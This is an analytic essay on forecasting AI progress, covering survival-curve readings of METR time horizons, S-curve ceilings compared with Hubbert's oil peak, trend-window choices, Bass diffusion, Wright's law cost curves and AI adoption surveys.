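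GPT-5 had a value of about 1.4 in METR's current data, which corresponds to a shape of roughly 2.2. Nine of the ten leading models had shapes clearly above 1, which would mean that their hazard rises during a task, the opposite of what Hamilton and Ord had concluded from METR's data. But when Zhao dropped the tasks with estimated times and kept only those that METR had timed with people, none of the ten was clearly above 1. Runs launched together may also share a technical fault, which makes them agree more and pushes the estimated shape up. The checks consistently supported only the weaker finding that there is no clear evidence of a falling hazard.

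### Is the start of a long task as easy as a short task?

Even after correction for frailty, the shape describes what happens within a task only under what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that the first hour of a four-hour task is exactly as hard as a one-hour task. The equivalent assumption in medicine is rarely in doubt, because a patient's first year after surgery does not depend on whether the doctors plan to follow them for one year or five. But a four-hour programming task may come with more files and longer instructions from the start.

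METR's data don't include the same task at two lengths, so they can't be used to check this directly. Zhao proved that results recorded only at the end of a task can reveal a violation only in special cases, such as when a longer version of a task has a higher success rate than a shorter one. As long as the success rate falls with length, a single survival curve can always fit the results, whatever happened at the start of the long tasks.

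Zhao therefore built a task that could be lengthened without changing its beginning. The model receives a starting number and two lists of coefficients, and must repeatedly compute $x_k = a_k x_{k-1} + b_k$. The first 24 steps of a 48-step problem are the same as in its 24-step version. Zhao ran four preregistered experiments, each using 100 new problems with eight runs at each length.

The assumption failed in all four experiments. In the first, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it went on to step 48, a drop of 15.5 percentage points on identical steps. The second experiment repeated the comparison at two settings for output randomness, and accuracy fell by 14.0 and 12.8 points. In the third, it fell by 9.5 points. The fourth used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, on problems of 48 and 96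 steps, and accuracy on the shared 48 steps fell by 31.5 points.

Much of the drop in accuracy came from the longer lists. In the third experiment, doubling the lists while still asking for only 24 answers cut accuracy by 11.5 points, although it added just 144 tokens to the prompt. Asking for all 48 answers made little further difference. With gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half the drop, and asking for more answers also lowered accuracy. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and set steps 25 to 48 as a new problem, its error rate returned to about that of a short task.

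Zhao could also compare the shape estimated from final results with the shape within runs, because every step had a known answer. In one comparison, the estimates were 7.45 and 4.20. Some of the apparent rise in hazard came from long problems being harder at the start. This casts doubt on the high shapes in METR's data too, but an arithmetic puzzle given to two open models can't show how large the effect is in software work. To measure it there, testers would need tasks with shared beginnings and a record of whether each run was still correct at fixed checkpoints.

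### Prediction without a cause of death

A forecaster can still use the curves to predict success at other task lengths. In the invented example with easy and hard tasks, the averages were right even though the fall in hazard was an illusion. A forecaster who knows an agent's results on 15-minute and one-hour tasks can make a reasonable estimate for two-hour tasks, provided the new tasks resemble the old ones.

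The simple exponential has also done fairly well on tasks other than METR's. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, tried it on 50 problems from a website of computational mathematics puzzles, using the fastest human solvers to set each problem's length. After they grouped the problems by length, the curve explained a median of 92% of the variation across the 22 best-covered AI set-ups. Grouping removes a lot of noise, so that figure makes the fit look better than it is. The curve can also fit when the constant hazard isn't literally true. Holmes and Schmitt warn against taking it literally here, because a Project Euler problem often depends on finding one good idea rather than completing a long series of steps without a mistake.

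Prediction does require human time to be a good guide to difficulty, which is the carry-over condition about the horizontal-axis variable. METR left one set of tasks out of its main comparison across domains because human time predicted success on them too weakly for a time horizon to be meaningful. Extrapolating to much longer tasks is also risky. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and the table shows that reasonable curves can be far apart only three doublings beyond the half-life.

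To learn why agents fail, researchers have to examine what happens during the runs. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number attached to each. At every turn the model looked up a word and added its number to a running total, so it needed no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, yet within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half its runs. Accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on.

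The team then edited the record of earlier answers that the model could see. Even with only correct answers in the record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. The model made more new mistakes when the team inserted more wrong answers. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reason before answering mostly did not.

Failures can also cluster at particular times. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) has models play a character who must hold off eating for 19 simulated minutes, and it records when each lapse occurs. GPT-4o-mini's hazard was low and nearly flat. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite mostly lapsed in the first two or three minutes, while Llama 3.1 8B's hazard peaked early and again after minute 14. A single Weibull curve can't have two peaks, and METR's end-of-task results would not have shown them.

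The cause of failure matters to a forecaster because different causes have different remedies. If agents fail because they build on their own mistakes, models that reason before answering may remove much of the problem at once, in which case an extrapolated horizon will be too low. If long tasks are harder from the first minute, splitting them up and checking intermediate results could help without a new model. Both kinds of failure can produce the same survival curve.

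## Does an S-curve show where AI capability will level off?

A survival curve describes a single AI model, but forecasts of future models depend on the trend in time horizons across releases, which has looked exponential so far. Exponential growth can't continue forever, and several researchers have fitted S-curves to the record of AI progress to estimate where it will level off.

### Why early data hide the ceiling

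At the start, a logistic curve with ceiling $K$ follows an exponential, $E(t) = K e^{r(t - t_0)}$. Rewriting the logistic equation in terms of $E$ shows when the two separate:

$$y(t) = \frac{E(t)}{1 + E(t)/K}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{y(t)}{E(t)} = 1 - \frac{y(t)}{K}$$

A quantity that has reached 5% of its ceiling is 5% below the exponential. At the midpoint it is 50% below. Suppose something starts at about 1 and at first doubles every year:

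| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.7 | 13.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 72 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

After four years the two S-curves are only 12% apart, even though one ceiling is ten times the other. A forecaster can bring them even closer by also adjusting the starting value and growth rate.

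Measurements of AI are much less precise than that. According to a research note by METR (2026), a model's time horizon is often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and an S-curve doesn't fall that far below the exponential until its midpoint. Adding more models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. METR tests them on largely the same tasks, so an odd batch of tasks at one length distorts the result for every model with a time horizon near that length.

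METR does not fit a logistic curve to its trend, partly because small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes". Its other reason, that growth shows no sign of slowing, is weaker because an S-curve would also show no sign of slowing in its early years.

### Hubbert's oil peak

The best-known forecast of this kind is the one M. King Hubbert, a geophysicist at Shell, made for American oil in 1956. He reasoned that yearly production would rise, peak and fall, and that the area under the curve of yearly production had to equal all the oil that companies would ever extract. Production would peak around 1965 if that total was 150 billion barrels, or around 1970 if it was 200 billion. In later work Hubbert described the running total of oil produced with a logistic curve, whose midpoint is the year of peak production.

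Production peaked in 1970, at about 9.6 million barrels a day. Hubbert had taken the ceiling from geologists' estimates of how much oil was in the ground, not from the production figures, which were still rising. The estimates could be fairly rough, because when consumption is growing quickly, a third more oil delays the peak by only about five years.

By 2008 output had fallen to about 5 million barrels a day. Then companies combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing to release oil from shale, and in 2018 production passed the 1970 record. It has since exceeded 13 million barrels a day. Hubbert's ceiling applied to conventional oil fields and did not cover shale.

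AI forecasters are worse off than Hubbert was in 1956. A new method can also raise the ceiling on AI capability, and they have no equivalent of the geologists' estimates, so they have to estimate the ceiling from the curve itself. The table shows that this is nearly impossible before growth slows.

### METR's trend up to November 2026

In January 2026 METR re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of 228 tasks. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days, still about the seven months that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* had reported, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

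Some of that speed-up came from changing the set of tasks. On the old set, the last two figures were 165 and 109 days. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line steeper even though the models were the same.

METR was also running out of long tasks. The new set had 31 that would take a person eight hours or more, none longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of them. By March 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, which fell to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the tasks that anyone can read online. The estimate could also fall when the model's results improved. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because a few failures on easy tasks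 had made the fitted success curve too shallow.

A benchmark score flattens as a model approaches full marks, and a forecaster might mistake this for the top of an S-curve. Time-horizon estimates have the opposite problem, because once a model can do nearly all the tasks, little limits the estimate from above. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. METR judged from this and other evidence that the model was roughly on trend.

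METR has since added much longer tasks. It published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

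That trend covers work whose results a computer can check. METR also tried tasks that depend on judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It asked models to design evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So even a perfect forecast of the main trend could be a poor guide to when AI will be able to choose a good research direction, much as Hubbert's curve was a poor guide to shale.

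The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, a possible bias that has not been tested.

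### A midpoint in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, challenged METR's reading of its own data. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had reported that such a curve would not reach its midpoint until far in the future. The curve Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted reached its midpoint on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper's publication.

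An S-curve is at half its ceiling at the midpoint, so we can work out the ceiling from the midpoint's date. On the old set of tasks, METR measured 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released that April, and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. The curve must have been at about 100 minutes at the midpoint in early June, which puts the ceiling at about 200 minutes. As a check, an S-curve with that midpoint, a ceiling of 210 minutes and an initial growth rate of 0.95% a day gives 58 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 174 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, compared with the 56 and 173 that METR measured.

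In December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper, METR had already published an estimate above the curve's ceiling, 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The uncertainty ranged from under two hours to 21 hours, so this one result did not refute the curve. METR later estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. It used newer tasks, which had raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%, but raising the ceiling by the same percentage brings it only to about five hours. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a working week is 12 times the original ceiling.

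The ceiling came out so low largely because Ge and colleagues fitted the curve to minutes, whereas METR fits its trend to the logarithm of minutes. A least-squares fit minimises the sum of the squared errors. Giving GPT-4 twice its measured 5.4 minutes adds 29 to that sum, while missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by 10% adds 299. The years of doubling before 2025 therefore have almost no effect on the curve's shape, which is determined by the last few models.

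From Claude 3.7 Sonnet onwards, those models had horizons of 56, 94, 109, 138 and 173 minutes. The rise from 56 to 173 minutes took 268 days, which means doubling every 165 days, exactly the pace METR had found on the same tasks for all models since 2023. This is so even though the horizons, plotted in minutes, rise in a roughly straight line, like the middle of an S-curve. Measuring from o3 instead gives a doubling time of about eight months, which hints at slowing, but the difference is well within the error on o3's own horizon, which could have been anywhere from 48 to 165 minutes.

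Logarithms suit these data better because the errors are proportional. An error of ten minutes would be enormous for GPT-4 and trivial for Opus 4.6. Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because METR didn't try to minimise errors in minutes.

Their second model has a better argument behind it. It treats a model's horizon $h$ as the product of two technologies:

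$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\big)$$

Here $d$ is the release date, $b$ is the ability of the base model and $r$ is the gain from training it to reason before answering. Both $b$ and $r$ follow S-curves, whose sizes are set by $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, and $r$ is included only for models that reason. On this account, base models improved quickly until scaling them became too expensive, and then gains from reasoning kept the total rising. Successive technologies that each level off can together look like one long exponential, but the growth stops if no new technology follows.

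This is a good reason not to treat a smooth past as a guarantee, but it does not explain why progress sped up. In the simplified version that Ge and colleagues analyse mathematically, growth slows each time one of the technologies passes its midpoint, while METR's doubling times have shortened.

The fitted midpoints were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stayed close to METR's original trend until about 3 July 2026 and then flattened. An S-curve can at most double after its midpoint, so the reasoning part could have added at most one more doubling after June, and the base part less than that. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would have completed the reasoning part's doubling by late September, and METR's November update reported no plateau.

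The forecast was also too low before it flattened. If the time horizon doubles every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes, it reaches only about six and a half hours by July 2026, but Opus 4.6 already had roughly twice that in February.

Other evidence suggests that progress got faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR report from early November on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. The report estimates that capabilities are advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

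Ge and colleagues wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. They were right that curve-fitting alone can't rule out a plateau. But they also wrote that the data supported a plateau about as well as continued growth. The 200-minute ceiling is poor evidence for that, because it depended on measuring errors in minutes and came from a fit that left out the highest horizon METR had published.

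### Counting systems and papers

A year earlier, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, had added S-curves together instead of multiplying them:

$$L(t) = a_0 + \sum_i \frac{a_i}{1 + e^{-(t - m_i)/w_i}}$$

One study gave each wave of AI research its own height $a_i$, midpoint $m_i$ and width $w_i$. It fitted this model to the running total of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023 and checked the result against the number of AI papers posted online since 2008. It concluded that the current wave would grow fastest around 2024 and fade around 2035–2040 unless someone made a fundamental breakthrough.

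The midpoint again implies a ceiling, because if the wave was growing fastest in 2024, it will produce about as many well-known systems after that year as before it. But the data end in 2023, so the whole second half of the curve is extrapolation. Jin and colleagues also fitted the curve to the counts themselves by least squares, which gives the most weight to recent years, when the totals are largest.

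More fundamentally, these counts don't measure ability. A running total of systems goes up by one whether the new system can write a paragraph or do a week of programming. Companies could release fewer models while each improved on the last by more than before, and the curve would show AI maturing. Jin and colleagues conclude that a technological singularity, in which AI surpasses people across the board and keeps improving itself, is unlikely in the foreseeable future. The number of systems and papers can't support that conclusion, even if the curve fits the counts perfectly.

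Both papers predict a plateau only if no major breakthrough arrives. With the same exception, shale would not have counted against Hubbert's curve either. The exception is reasonable, but forecasters then need to know how often breakthroughs happen, which they can't learn from a fitted S-curve.

### Which months count as the trend?

Forecasters who extend the exponential don't have to guess a ceiling, but they still have to decide how far back to start the trend. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at around 135 days for that year, 185 for 2024 and 210 over the longer record. Each period is a reference class. A forecaster who starts in 2019 assumes that the next models will improve as models have since GPT-2, while one who starts in 2024 assumes that only the most recent models are comparable.

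On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, forecast the longest measured horizon at the end of the year. The longest was then Opus 4.5's, at about five hours. Cotra calculated that it would reach a little under 20 hours if the trend since 2019 continued. Because progress might have sped up recently, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours.

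Anthropic released Opus 4.6 a few weeks later, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The estimate was very uncertain, ranging from 5.3 to 66 hours, but Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once. Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the forecast already felt much too conservative, and now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could still be measured.

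The table extends METR's January 2026 doubling times from a horizon of five hours in late November 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5.

| Models used for the trend | Doubling time | Horizon in September 2026 | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 14 hours | 21 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 23 hours | 42 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 48 hours | 115 hours |

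By the end of the year, the shortest window gives a horizon more than five times that of the longest, though both assume the same curve shape. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, has a horizon of about a working week, or 40 hours. The forecast from the shortest window came closest, and the horizon had reached Cotra's 80th percentile for December more than three months early. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would be around 80 hours at the end of the year, so the revised guess may be somewhat too high.

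One success doesn't make the shortest window the best choice in general. It contains the fewest models, and its forecast would have been badly wrong if the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 had come from a one-off increase in reasoning training. Using it meant assuming that whatever had sped up progress would last at least another year, which the plotted points could not show.

Cotra also doubted that the time horizon would stay meaningful for very long tasks. An hour of debugging is almost impossible to split among several people, but a month-long software project usually divides into parts, and a year-long one nearly always does. An AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much larger projects by assigning the parts to copies of itself and keeping good records. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't work fully, since dividing up a six-month project well might take two months.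 But if it works even fairly well, the horizon could rise sharply without a comparable gain in underlying ability.

### What would a bend in the line mean?

The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, but they did not dispute the exponential growth in METR's plot. Neither they nor METR uses release dates to estimate a model's horizon, so the trend is not built into the estimates.

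Their finding raises doubt about the shorter windows. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, so trends that begin in 2023 or 2024 start within the flat stretch, where horizons can rise quickly with little gain in ability. The recent pace doesn't seem to depend on that stretch. GPT-5 was already well past it in August 2025, with a horizon of 214 minutes, and going from there to a working week in 13 months still means doubling in under four months. This comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between.

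Nguyen and Fithian also gave each AI an ability score that doesn't use hours. After rescaling, the scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.996. They suggest that METR's plot may be a good record of ability even where its labels in hours are misleading.

The match holds for tasks of up to about 30 hours, the longest in the data Nguyen and Fithian used. They see no reason why difficulty should keep rising in the same way beyond that. If it rises more steeply for tasks that take weeks, steady gains in ability will produce ever smaller gains in the time horizon, and the line will bend like an S-curve even though AI is nowhere near a ceiling. If very long tasks are hardly harder than week-long ones, as Cotra's argument about dividing up projects suggests, the line will turn upwards. Nguyen and Fithian propose plotting how hard each task is for AI against the time it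 takes people, to distinguish these cases from a real change in AI progress.

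## Does AI spread and get cheaper as earlier technologies did?

Forecasters need to predict how many people will use AI and what it will cost, as well as how capable it will become. Long records of earlier products can help with the first two. The number of users is easier to predict than capability in one respect, because it can't exceed the number of people.

### The Bass model

The standard model of how a new product spreads comes from Frank Bass, a marketing scholar who published it in 1969. If $m$ people will eventually adopt the product and $Y$ have done so already, new adopters arrive at the rate

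$$\frac{dY}{dt} = p\,(m - Y) + \frac{q}{m}\,Y\,(m - Y)$$

The $p$ term represents innovators, who adopt regardless of what others do, perhaps after seeing an advertisement. The $q$ term represents imitators, who adopt because others have.

The imitation term has the same form as the term for new infections in Kermack and McKendrick's epidemic model, with adopters in place of infected people and everyone else in place of susceptible people. Adopters never recover, so the total rises until it reaches $m$. If $p$ is zero, the equation becomes the logistic equation. If $q$ is zero, everyone who has not yet adopted has the same chance of adopting each year, known in survival analysis as a constant hazard.

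Typical values for consumer goods are about 0.03 for $p$ and 0.38 for $q$, with time in years. A product with those values reaches 4% of its eventual adopters after one year, 33% after five and 81% after ten. New adoptions peak a little after the sixth year.

A forecaster can estimate $m$ from a census or a survey of buyers, but cannot be sure how many of the people who could adopt a product ever will.

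### Copying the curve of a similar product

A product that is not yet on sale has no sales figures to fit, so forecasters often copy $p$ and $q$ from an earlier product and estimate $m$ separately. *The use of analogies in forecasting* (Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran, 2013) describes how Bass and colleagues did this for satellite television. They asked managers whether subscriptions from 1994 to 1999 would follow the pattern of colour television in the 1960s or cable television in the 1980s. The managers picked cable. The results looked promising, but the check used only five observations.

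Surveys of companies show that managers' judgment is the most common forecasting method, according to *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series* (Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva, 2014). The paper recommends building the forecast around a formal model instead.

The 2013 paper tested the copying method on electronic goods sold in the United States. Goodwin and colleagues fitted the Bass model to 23 products launched before 1995, such as fax machines and camcorders, and used the results to forecast yearly sales of 21 later ones, including digital cameras and smartphones. They measured similarity by comparing features such as portability, entertainment use and the number of days an average earner had to work to afford the product. The table gives the average error as a share of each product's mean yearly sales.

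| Source of $p$ and $q$ | Average error |
|---|---|
| The new product's own sales, fitted afterwards | 14% |
| Best single earlier product, chosen with hindsight | 30% |
| All 23 earlier products | 53% |
| Five most similar products | 53% |
| Single most similar product | 65% |
| One earlier product chosen at random | 69% |
| Published averages for consumer electronics (two sets) | 69% and 103% |

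Forecasts based on the single most similar product were not significantly more accurate than forecasts based on a random one. For DVD players, the most similar product gave an error of 113%, compared with an average of 51% for a random product and 16% for the five most similar products combined. Averaging more products improved accuracy up to about five or six, and made little difference after that. Real forecasts would probably be less accurate than these results suggest, because the researchers took each new product's market size from its actual sales, which a forecaster would not know in advance.

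Choosing products from the same industry doesn't solve the problem either. Goodwin and colleagues also examined 54 products launched between 1815 and 1991, and found no significant difference in $p$ or $q$ between groups as different as agricultural equipment, medical equipment and consumer electronics. Launch date mattered more than industry. In their own data, $q$ was much higher for products launched after 1995, perhaps because the internet spread word of mouth or because prices fell faster. A forecaster in 1995 who relied on older products would have tended to underestimate imitation.

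### Wright's law

Costs follow regularities of their own. In 1936 Theodore Wright observed that the cost of making an aeroplane fell by a fixed share each time the total number ever made doubled. As a formula,

$$c = a\,x^{-b}$$

where $c$ is the cost of one unit, $x$ is cumulative output, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Each doubling of $x$ multiplies the cost by $2^{-b}$. For space launches, *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that a 1% rise in the total payload ever launched goes with a 0.34% fall in the cost per kilogram. That makes $b$ about 0.34, so each doubling cuts the cost by about 21%.

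The main alternative to Wright's law is a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year regardless of output. The difference matters to governments because buying more of a technology would lower its cost under Wright's law but not under Moore's.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these and several other laws on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They fitted each law to the early years of a technology's record and compared its forecasts with the later years. Wright's law did best, and Moore's law was close behind.

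The two laws did about equally well because output usually grew exponentially. If $x$ grows as $e^{gt}$, Wright's law makes cost fall as $e^{-bgt}$, which is Moore's law. Their forecasts differ only when the growth rate of output changes. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' errors usually have the same sign and a similar size, so agreement between them gives a forecaster little independent confirmation.

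Nagy and colleagues found that errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between forecasting laws. To pool the data, they explicitly assumed that all technologies come from one ensemble and differ only in their parameters. Such a broad reference class is useful for estimating how wrong a forecast is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, showed that forecast errors for 53 technologies, suitably scaled, follow roughly the same distribution. A forecaster can use that distribution to put error bars on forecasts for a technology with a short record.

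But Nagy and colleagues included only technologies with at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data, for a unit that stayed the same throughout. Failed products rarely have such records, so successes are probably overrepresented. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) points out that most technologies have not become cheaper after inflation. Coal, oil and gas cost about what they did 140 years ago, and nuclear power has become more expensive. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether the new technology is more like transistors or coal before using either law to predict a steep fall in cost.

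### Solar power from 2010 to 2020

Energy modellers made that decision badly for solar power. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections of solar costs for 2010 to 2020, which nine teams produced with the kind of model that informs international climate policy. The projected fall averaged 2.6% a year, and no projection reached 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, that rate cuts costs by 80%, compared with 23% at the average projected rate.

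Many of these models did use Wright's law, but modellers added minimum costs and maximum installation rates, partly to stop the models from switching to solar implausibly fast. Actual costs repeatedly fell below those minimums. In effect, the modellers compared solar with established energy sources, whose costs stabilise and whose share of supply changes slowly. The same kind of model has done better on fossil fuels, for which that comparison is sound.

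Cost-curve forecasters instead compared solar with technologies that had been getting cheaper for decades. According to Way and colleagues, a 2010 forecast using Wright's law came far closer to solar's actual cost in 2020 than any model projection from that time. The modellers call their results projections, not forecasts, but policymakers rely on them to judge what an energy transition would cost.

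Cost curves can also underestimate how fast costs fall. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a test on six energy technologies in which both expert estimates and cost-curve methods tended to predict slower falls than occurred. A rough calculation gives the same result for solar. Solar output grew by about 44% a year over three decades, and a common estimate is that each doubling cuts the cost by about 20%. These figures imply a fall of 11% a year, which is much closer to the actual rate than 2.6% but still too low.

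Wright's law also requires a forecast of future output, which energy modellers had underestimated too. Way and colleagues backtested the law on solar, wind and batteries, and most later costs fell within its 95% ranges. But they used the actual later output, which a forecaster in 2010 would have had to guess.

### Will AI spread like electricity?

The best-known comparison between AI and older technologies is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, not years, because companies have to turn new methods into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change around them. Each step limits how fast AI can spread, so a sudden gain in ability need not cause a sudden change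 in the economy.

The main example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electrification barely registered in productivity statistics. Factory owners found that electric power alone didn't save them much. The large gains came after they redesigned whole factories around the production line, retrained workers and gave them more autonomy.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI because much of the knowledge in an organisation is not written down, and because mistakes can do serious harm. Epic, a medical software company, developed a sepsis prediction tool that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict.

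Customising AI for each business also costs money. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* reports that AI could technically automate 80% of computer vision tasks, but that far fewer are worth paying to automate.

In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor criticise a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far faster than Instagram, Spotify or Netflix. They think these are poor comparisons because a social network isn't much use until other people join, Spotify was at first invitation-only, and Netflix required a subscription. ChatGPT apparently took another year to reach 200 million users. Threads, Meta's social network, also grew very quickly at first and then disappointed.

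Their own choice of electricity can be challenged in the same way. The economist Paul Krugman calls it a good choice but wants to give equal weight to two other episodes: the great productivity boom after the Second World War, which happened without radical new technologies, and the information technology boom of the 1990s and 2000s, which ended disappointingly early. So a slow start followed by large gains is only one possible pattern. The electronics test is another reason to be cautious about relying on one comparison, although it concerned product sales, not productivity.

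Other replies concern AI itself. Steve Newman's *Lab vs. Life* looks for the assumptions that lead to slow timelines, and asks whether companies can develop AGI in the lab, without learning from real-world use. If AI has to learn by doing real work, slow adoption will also slow its development. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast the game-playing program AlphaZero, which could learn within hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which needed more than two decades of testing and improvement because crashes are dangerous.

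Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, was surprised that the essay barely discusses AI that improves itself. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the AI system, such as regulation. But they accept that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve self-improvement.

### How many people use AI?

In the United States, 62% of people used generative AI by May 2026, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, which combines several surveys. A study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite put the figure at 40% of adults in August 2024 and estimated that about 20% of adults had adopted personal computers within three years of the first mass-market models.

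AI has also spread faster than the Bass model predicts for a typical consumer product. The model predicts that such a product will reach 19% of its eventual adopters in three and a half years. AI reached 62% of the whole population about three and a half years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

If the surveys are comparable, the two US figures also allow a simple forecast. About 40% of people started using AI in the first 21 months, and about 37% of the rest started in the next 21. A non-user's chance of starting was therefore nearly the same in both periods, which fits a curve where $q$ is zero and everyone eventually adopts. But if only 70% of people will ever use AI, the same figures fit a curve with strong imitation and a $q$ of about 0.58. The forecast for November 2028 is 81% if everyone eventually adopts and 69% if the ceiling is 70%. The gap is small compared with the fivefold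 range in the time-horizon forecasts, because adoption cannot exceed 100% of the population.

The number of users is a poor measure of AI's economic effect, though, because it counts occasional and daily users equally. Only about a quarter of users, or roughly 16% of the population, said they used AI every day. In 2024, 40% of adults used generative AI, but it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, measured by hours, AI may well have spread more slowly than the personal computer, which was far more expensive to try. Of the three surveys of AI use at work, two now show it rising towards 50% of workers and one shows it falling.

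Firms may be closer than individuals to a ceiling on AI use. In surveys of senior executives in seven countries between May and July 2026, US firms reported the highest use of AI. Firms in most of these countries expected to use less generative AI over the next three years but more of other kinds of AI, such as robotics. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that, on balance, only 4% of firms expected to go from using no AI to using some.

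If the executives are right, most of the growth will have to come from firms that already use AI. Their expectations are weak evidence, because it is hard to predict their firms' AI use three years ahead when the products change every few months. The number of firms using AI is also a poor guide to spending, since existing customers can buy much more, and AI revenue has grown faster than most forecasters expected.

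### The price of a fixed level of performance

A forecaster applying cost curves to AI needs a unit that stays the same over time. A fixed score on a benchmark is a better unit than a million tokens, because a token from a 2026 model can be worth far more than one from 2023. Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the price of matching GPT-4's performance on a set of very hard science questions was falling about 40-fold a year. Across the benchmarks and score levels it studied, the fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

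A 40-fold fall in one year is a drop of 97.5%. Way and colleagues give annual falls of 40–50% for transistors and optical fibres, which are among the fastest-improving technologies in their comparison. Treating AI as a typical member of the class would therefore have led to a forecast that was far too slow. Extending the 40-fold rate for a decade, which implies that the price falls by a factor of about $10^{16}$, would also be a mistake, because analysts can track a given level of performance only from when a model first reaches it, and that is when there is the most waste to remove.

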